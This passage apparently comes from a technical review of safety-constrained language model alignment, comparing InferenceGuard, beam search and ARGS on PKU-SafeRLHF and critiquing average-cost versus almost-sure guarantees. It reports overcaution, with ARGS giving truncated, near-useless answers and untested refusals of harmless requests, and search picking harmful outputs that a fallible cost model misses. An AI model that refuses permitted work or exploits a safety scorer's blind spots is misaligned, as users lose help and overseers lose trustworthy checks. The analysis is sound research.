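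The team tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. The table compares the version of InferenceGuard that uses the critic with three other ways of choosing text. Two are forms of beam search, which also keeps the best of many candidates; one uses a fixed penalty of 5 times the cost, and the other uses a budget. The third, ARGS, chooses one token at a time, guided here by the cost model.

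| Method | Alpaca reward | Alpaca average cost | Alpaca within budget | Beaver reward | Beaver average cost | Beaver within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 76% |
| Beam search, fixed penalty | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50% | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87% |
| Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 0.64 | 59% | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97% |
| ARGS, cost model | 0.19 | −2.21 | 82% | 0.01 | −3.27 | 98% |
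| InferenceGuard | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% |

(The budget of 10 applies to a running total over the response, which appears to be on a different scale from the average cost.)

On Alpaca-7B, beam search with a fixed penalty had almost the same average cost as InferenceGuard, but only half of its responses stayed within the budget, compared with 91 per cent of InferenceGuard's. On Beaver, the fixed penalty produced a lower average cost than InferenceGuard but also more violations and a 16 per cent lower reward. The two-prompt example predicts this, because reward is lost when the penalty makes safe responses safer. However, the fixed penalty was not adjusted to meet an average limit, so a tuned multiplier might have done better.

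InferenceGuard lost no helpfulness compared with this baseline. Compared with beam search that tracks the budget, it lost 18 per cent of the reward on Alpaca-7B and less than 1 per cent on Beaver. The 18 per cent probably overstates the loss of useful help, because 41 per cent of beam search's responses exceeded the budget and some may have earned reward for harmful instructions. InferenceGuard's clearest drawback was that a response from Alpaca-7B took 71 seconds instead of 1.1.

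### Limits between an average and a guarantee

Some recent methods still limit average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost during text generation and, like InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks high confidence that the trained model satisfies its safety constraint, but this does not guarantee the safety of each response.

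*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) criticises average limits because they control rare, very harmful responses poorly. Its constraint compares the new model with a reference model and aims to make high costs less likely at every level:

$$\mathbb{P}(C_{\text{new}} > r) \le \mathbb{P}(C_{\text{ref}} > r) \quad \text{for every } r$$

Under this constraint, safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones, but the protection depends on the reference model. If half of that model's responses have costs above zero, the constraint allows the same for the new model.

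*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to individual examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. An average constraint needs one multiplier, but constraining every possible example requires infinitely many. The same problem arises in Feasible Actor-Critic with robot states.

### What "almost surely" covers

Ji and colleagues' main theorem extends Sauté RL's guarantee to language models, and it too requires an infinite penalty. The paper explains "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", but the term means a probability of exactly one.

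The actual algorithm uses a finite penalty, a limited number of candidates and a critic that can make mistakes. If every candidate fails a second time, it extends a quarter of them anyway. On Alpaca-7B, 9 per cent of responses exceeded the budget. On Beaver none did, but if the test covered all 3,400 prompts, that result is compatible with a true rate of about one violation per thousand responses.

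The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, but the cost model often outputs negative scores. If the running total includes these scores, harmless sentences can offset a harmful one within the same response.

Training alone cannot provide an almost-sure guarantee for an ordinary language model, because the model gives every token a probability above zero and so can produce any text. RePO can make harmful responses rarer, but the guarantee requires a rule that blocks them during generation.

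Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover only the cost model's score. Dai and colleagues' cost models agreed with annotators' safety labels 85 to 96 per cent of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another on safety only about two thirds of the time. A search can also select harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. If all 128 candidates are harmful and the cost model misses one harmful response in ten, about 13 candidates pass, and the search picks the one with the highest reward.

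InferenceGuard's test could not detect the cost model's mistakes, because that model both guided the search and graded the results. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o as a second judge of Alpaca-7B trained with RePO. On 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o rated 94 per cent of the responses as safe, close to the 96 per cent that the cost model rated as safe on the full test set. On prompts about physical safety from another dataset, GPT-4o rated only 49 per cent of the responses as safe.

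### Needless refusal

*AlphaAlign* (2025) defines the goal of safety training as refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones helpfully. Refusing a harmless request therefore loses return, just as a robot loses return by waiting when its path is clear.

The strict constraint itself rarely requires such refusals. *SafeDPO* shows that, under mild assumptions, the best policy for the original safety objective has an explicit formula. For the objective with a Kullback–Leibler term, a standard calculation gives

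$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\, \mathbf{1}\{C(x,y) \le 0\}$$

The best constrained policy is the best unconstrained policy with the harmful responses removed. If the unconstrained policy responds safely to a prompt with probability $p$, removing them lowers the objective for that prompt by $\beta \ln(1/p)$. With $p = 0.99$ the loss is $0.01\beta$, and with $p = 0.01$ it is $4.6\beta$. Almost all of the required loss therefore comes from prompts to which the unconstrained policy tends to respond harmfully.

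(SafeDPO trains on preference pairs instead of using a separate reward model. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, the method swaps the two responses when annotators preferred an unsafe one to a safe one, so that the safe response always wins.)

Errors in the cost model can still cause needless refusals. If the cost model wrongly scores a useful answer about medication as harmful, a strict constraint forbids that answer, and the lost reward is safe-set loss. A limit on average cost can allow the answer if safe responses to other prompts offset its score.

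ARGS with the cost model came closest to freezing. On Beaver, it kept 98 per cent of responses within the budget but earned almost no reward. Ji and colleagues explain that most ARGS answers were very short to avoid exceeding the budget, and some of the examples they print break off mid-sentence. InferenceGuard earned a reward of 10.27 on the same prompts without a violation, so nearly all of the lost reward was avoidable.

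None of the three main studies measured how often its model refused harmless requests. Their test prompts mostly concerned safety, and Peng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to prioritise harmlessness when comparing responses. A model that refused one in ten ordinary requests, such as how to kill weeds, could score the same on these tests as one that answered them all.
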